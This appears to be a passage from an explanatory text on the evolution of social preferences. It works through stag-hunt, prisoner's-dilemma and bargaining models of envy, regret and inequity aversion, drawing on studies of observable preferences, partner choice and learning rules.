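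In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, which separates utility from material payoffs. Each person has fixed preferences and does whatever gives them the highest utility. Those choices determine everyone's material payoffs, and preferences that lead to higher material payoffs become more common in the next generation.

### The stag hunt with evolving preferences

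Suppose 40% of a population is selfish and 60% is envious, with α = 1 and β = 0.25. People meet in random pairs and can't see each other's preferences, but they know what share of the population hunts stag. If the selfish people all hunt stag and the envious people all hunt hare, nobody wants to switch, because the share hunting stag, 40%, is above the selfish threshold and below the envious one. The first row of the table gives the material payoffs. In the second row, a quarter of the population has regret without envy (α = 0, β = 0.6) and the rest is selfish.

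| Share hunting stag | Stag hunters | Their payoff | Hare hunters | Their payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Selfish | 2.0 | Envious | 1.8 |
| 25% | Regretful | 1.25 | Selfish | 1.5 |

Selfish preferences spread in both cases until everyone makes the same choice. In the first case, once selfish people make up 59% of the population, stag becomes the better choice for envious people too. Everyone then hunts stag and earns 5, so selection stops with 41% of the population as envious as before. In the second case, the regretful people decline to 21% and then switch to hare, so everyone earns 1. If the regretful people had started out as more than a third of the population, the selfish people would have done better by hunting stag too.

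No type can earn more than the selfish type in this model, because a selfish person always takes the action that earns more against the current population. *Smart Transformations* (2015) makes a similar point more generally, noting that the indirect approach leads to no new results when preferences are unobservable. It also argues for studying many games together.

At a settled convention, however, people of every type hunt whatever everyone else hunts, for any levels of envy and regret that Fehr and Schmidt allow. Selection therefore works against envy and regret only while the population is between conventions. Since a large population may stay at one convention for a very long time, chance could easily change the share of envious people more than selection does.

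### When other people know

Envy can benefit the person who feels it if others know about it and respond. In the earlier example of dividing a stag worth 20, a weaker hunter with α = 0.5 could hold out for 7, while a selfish one would accept 4. But if the stronger hunter didn't know about the envy and offered 5, the envious hunter would refuse and end up with a hare worth 4.

Güth and Yaari's original model relied on the same effect. They found that people who reject low offers in the ultimatum game can outcompete selfish people if players can observe each other's type. *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (Torsell, 2026) reviews later work on this condition. Huck and Oechssler showed that rejecting low offers can persist in a simpler version of the game even if players know only how common each type is. Kim and Lee found that inequity aversion evolves in a bargaining game when players know their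 partner's type, but not reliably when they are unsure of it.

Suppose people play a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and a share m of them are inequity-averse, with α = β = 0.5. If preferences are visible, the inequity-averse people can cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. They then earn 1 + 2m on average while selfish people earn 1, so inequity aversion spreads.

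If preferences are hidden, inequity-averse people cooperate only when more than 87.5% of the population does. If 90% of people are inequity-averse and cooperate, they earn 2.7 each while the selfish defectors earn 4.6, so the inequity-averse share falls. When it reaches 87.5%, everyone defects and selection stops, although most people are still inequity-averse.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) summarises more general results that Dekel and colleagues proved in 2007. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, only efficient outcomes can survive, but if nobody can see them, self-interested behaviour is robust.

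The argument for efficiency is known as the "secret handshake". In a population of hare hunters, a few newcomers who recognise one another could hunt stag together and hare with everyone else. If they make up a share m of the population, they earn 1 + 4m and the others earn 1, so they spread however few they are.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, object that the newcomers need a more complicated strategy than always hunting hare, and that this complexity lowers their payoff. If it lowered their payoff by 0.1 per hunt, for example, they would gain only once they made up more than 2.5% of the population, so a single newcomer would fail.

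People may also have good reason to hide what they want. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a selfish person who passes for inequity-averse gets 5 from an inequity-averse partner instead of 1. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) therefore lets the abilities to detect and fake preferences evolve together with the preferences.

### Preferences that have to serve in several games

Selection on preferences in the stag hunt stops once a convention settles, so whether envy and regret survive may depend on the other games people play. People would then bring the surviving preferences to the stag hunt the next time its convention was in doubt.

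*Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* (Güth and Napel, 2006) combines the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other has no say. The two games have opposite implications for inequality aversion when studied separately. A responder known to dislike inequality can get better offers, while a dictator who dislikes being ahead gives money away. In the combined environment, people's motives can differ permanently from material success, depending on the type of inequality aversion.

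Müller (2014) combined a dilemma, a coordination problem and a distribution problem in *The evolution of inequality aversion in a simplified game of life*. In the dilemma alone, inequality-averse people had an advantage. In the distribution problem alone, inequality-averse people on the favoured side were at a disadvantage, perhaps because someone who dislikes being ahead presses less hard for the larger share. When Müller combined the problems, selfish and inequality-averse people could coexist on the favoured side.

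Müller's result is a reason not to judge a preference by a single game. In the trading villages, for instance, hosts are the favoured side, and regret makes hosting less attractive without making travel more profitable. But the same regret could sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between people who recognise each other's preferences.

Playing many games may also explain why people have general preferences. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, complexity carries a penalty. When there is only one game, this favours people who always take the same action, but when there are many, having a separate rule for each incurs a larger penalty. In their numerical experiments, a large enough penalty on such rules led the population to maximise a utility that included concern for others.

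That concern was a fixed positive or negative weight on the other player's payoff, whoever was ahead, so it represents altruism or spite. We can't infer from the model whether envy and regret would do as well. The model also assumes that players know each other's preferences.

### Bargaining with the same partner

In Torsell's model, inequity aversion takes over even though nobody can observe anyone's preferences. People meet at random but keep the same partner for 50 rounds of a variant of the Nash demand game. In each round, each partner demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units out of 10, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than 10.

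The model has two types of player. One is selfish, and the other subtracts 0.25 times the payoff gap from its own payoff, so its envy and regret are both 0.25. All players start with random expectations and learn by fictitious play, choosing the best reply to how often their partner has made each demand so far.

| Pair | Runs ending in equal split | Average total payoff over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
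| Both selfish | 82% | 228 each |
| One of each | 90% | 223 for the selfish player, 236 for the other |
| Both inequity-averse | 95% | 234 each |

Inequity-averse people earn more than selfish people against either type of partner, so they take over from any starting share above zero. In simulations with 200 people, they took over in 990 of 1,000 populations.

Inequity-averse players do better partly because they are stubborn. They ask for the small share only when almost certain that their partner will demand the large one, so a selfish partner is more likely to give way. Unequal splits favoured the inequity-averse player in 7.2% of mixed runs and the selfish player in 2.1%. Two inequity-averse players also waste less because they reach an agreement after about three rounds, compared with six for two selfish players.

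This is consistent with the stag hunt calculation, where one person's choices didn't affect the rest of the population's behaviour, so no one could do better than to respond selfishly. Here, the partner adapts to the player, so being stubborn can change the partner's behaviour even if the partner doesn't know what causes it.

Stronger aversion did even better. Pairs with α = β = 1 split equally from the first round and earned the maximum of 250 each. This type earned at least as much as any weaker one against every partner tested. However, Fehr and Schmidt rule out a β this high for people.

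The result probably depends on an equal split being available. In the trading villages, which have no equal split, α = 0.5 on both sides could leave everyone with nothing. The advantage also nearly vanished when the unequal split was 6 to 4. Torsell cautions that the model, with only two types and one game, doesn't predict how common inequity aversion is among people.

### Learning rules with social preferences

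In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) also gave each player a randomly chosen, fixed partner, but let learning rules evolve. A player's strategy gives the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Selfish learners try small changes to their strategy and keep those that raise their own payoff. Under the competing rule, fairness-mediated team learning, players mostly keep changes that raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when the payoffs are far apart. Team learners need to know both players' payoffs, but not how the partner learns.

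In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, only about 6% of selfish pairs ended up cooperating, compared with most pairs that had at least one team learner. A team learner who starts from mutual defection occasionally cooperates to raise the pair's total payoff, and eventually finds a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner.

Selfish learning still won if success depended on payoffs after fewer than about 20 learning steps. When success depended on payoffs after about 60 steps, team learning took over from any starting share.

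Team learning also displaced selfish learning in the stag hunt when players had long enough to learn. Two team learners could still get stuck at all-hare, which can happen when neither can raise the total by switching alone. In the running example, one hunter who switches to stag raises the total from 2 to 3, so team learners should at least have a reason to try stag.

Selfish learning could survive in some games where taking turns is best for the pair. Selfish pairs in these games often reached efficient outcomes that favoured one player. Selection in the model depends only on each rule's average payoff, so this inequality didn't put selfish learning at a disadvantage.

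This does not necessarily mean that inequity aversion would displace selfishness. McAvoy and colleagues tested the parts of team learning separately against a selfish learner in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cared only about fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs, and one who cared only about the total payoff was exploited by the selfish partner.

Combining fairness with concern for one's own payoff worked about as well as selfish learning. That combination is the closest to the Fehr–Schmidt formula, so the study supports mixing fairness with efficiency much more than inequity aversion.

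People nevertheless seem to care about payoff gaps in repeated games. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants played a prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer. Always cooperating would have earned them the most, whether the program was generous or extortionate. Cooperation rose from 31% to 85% against the generous program but was only 33% at the end against the extortionate one. Cooperating would have increased the extortionate program's lead over them. The difference in cooperation disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer. Either envy or a wish to punish unfair treatment would explain these results.

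### Avoiding unequal partners

Inequity aversion, particularly regret, might also survive by affecting whom people deal with. PsyPost reports a proposal by Brosnan and de Waal that people give up an advantage to avoid upsetting a cooperative partner, who might otherwise start a conflict or leave.

Ahmed and Karlapalem (2014), in *Inequity Aversion and the Evolution of Cooperation*, built a model in which agents avoid anyone much richer or poorer than themselves. Each agent always cooperates or always defects in a prisoner's dilemma. Agents can't see each other's type or past behaviour, only how much each has earned so far in the current generation. An agent looks at a few others, picks the one whose earnings are closest to its own, and plays with probability

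exp[−(λ₁ + λ₂) · gap]

where λ₁ and λ₂ measure the two agents' aversion to inequality. If both are 1 and the gap is 1, they play with probability 0.14. Agents with higher material payoffs have more offspring, who inherit both their type and their λ, with some mutation.

When defectors are common, inequity aversion helps cooperators. A defector who exploits a cooperator earns more than the cooperator, and cooperators with similar earnings then tend to play with each other. But once nearly everyone cooperates, an agent who rejects partners misses profitable games, so tolerance spreads and defectors can return. In one run, the cooperators' average aversion (λ) fell from 4.2 to 0.3 over 400 generations, and the share of cooperators fell from 84% to 8%.

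Inequity aversion survived in cycles when agents could meet anyone. It was much steadier when agents lived on a grid and met only their neighbours. In both versions, cooperation disappeared once its cost reached half its benefit. Since λ affects only whom an agent plays with, the model doesn't show that envy or regret about payoffs within a game would survive.

In Wang and Wu's model, any two agents can leave their partners and agree on how to play together if both would be better off. Selfish agents don't necessarily prevail, because they may be stuck with inefficient play. Nor do agents who care only about the pair's total payoff, because they may accept a bad deal for themselves.

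If preferences are visible, people who put efficiency first and their own payoff second can prevail. They end up sharing equally without envy or regret, because anyone who gets too little can find a similar partner and agree to a fair division. If preferences are hidden, these people can lose their advantage, but people who value only interactions with their own type and maximise the total payoff within such pairs still prevail.

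When preferences are visible and people choose their partners freely, selection in the stag hunt favors no type of preference. Any two people who are not already hunting stag together could agree to do so and get 5 each, which is the most that anyone with non-negative α and β can get. All-stag is therefore the only stable outcome, and envious, regretful and selfish people all earn the same.
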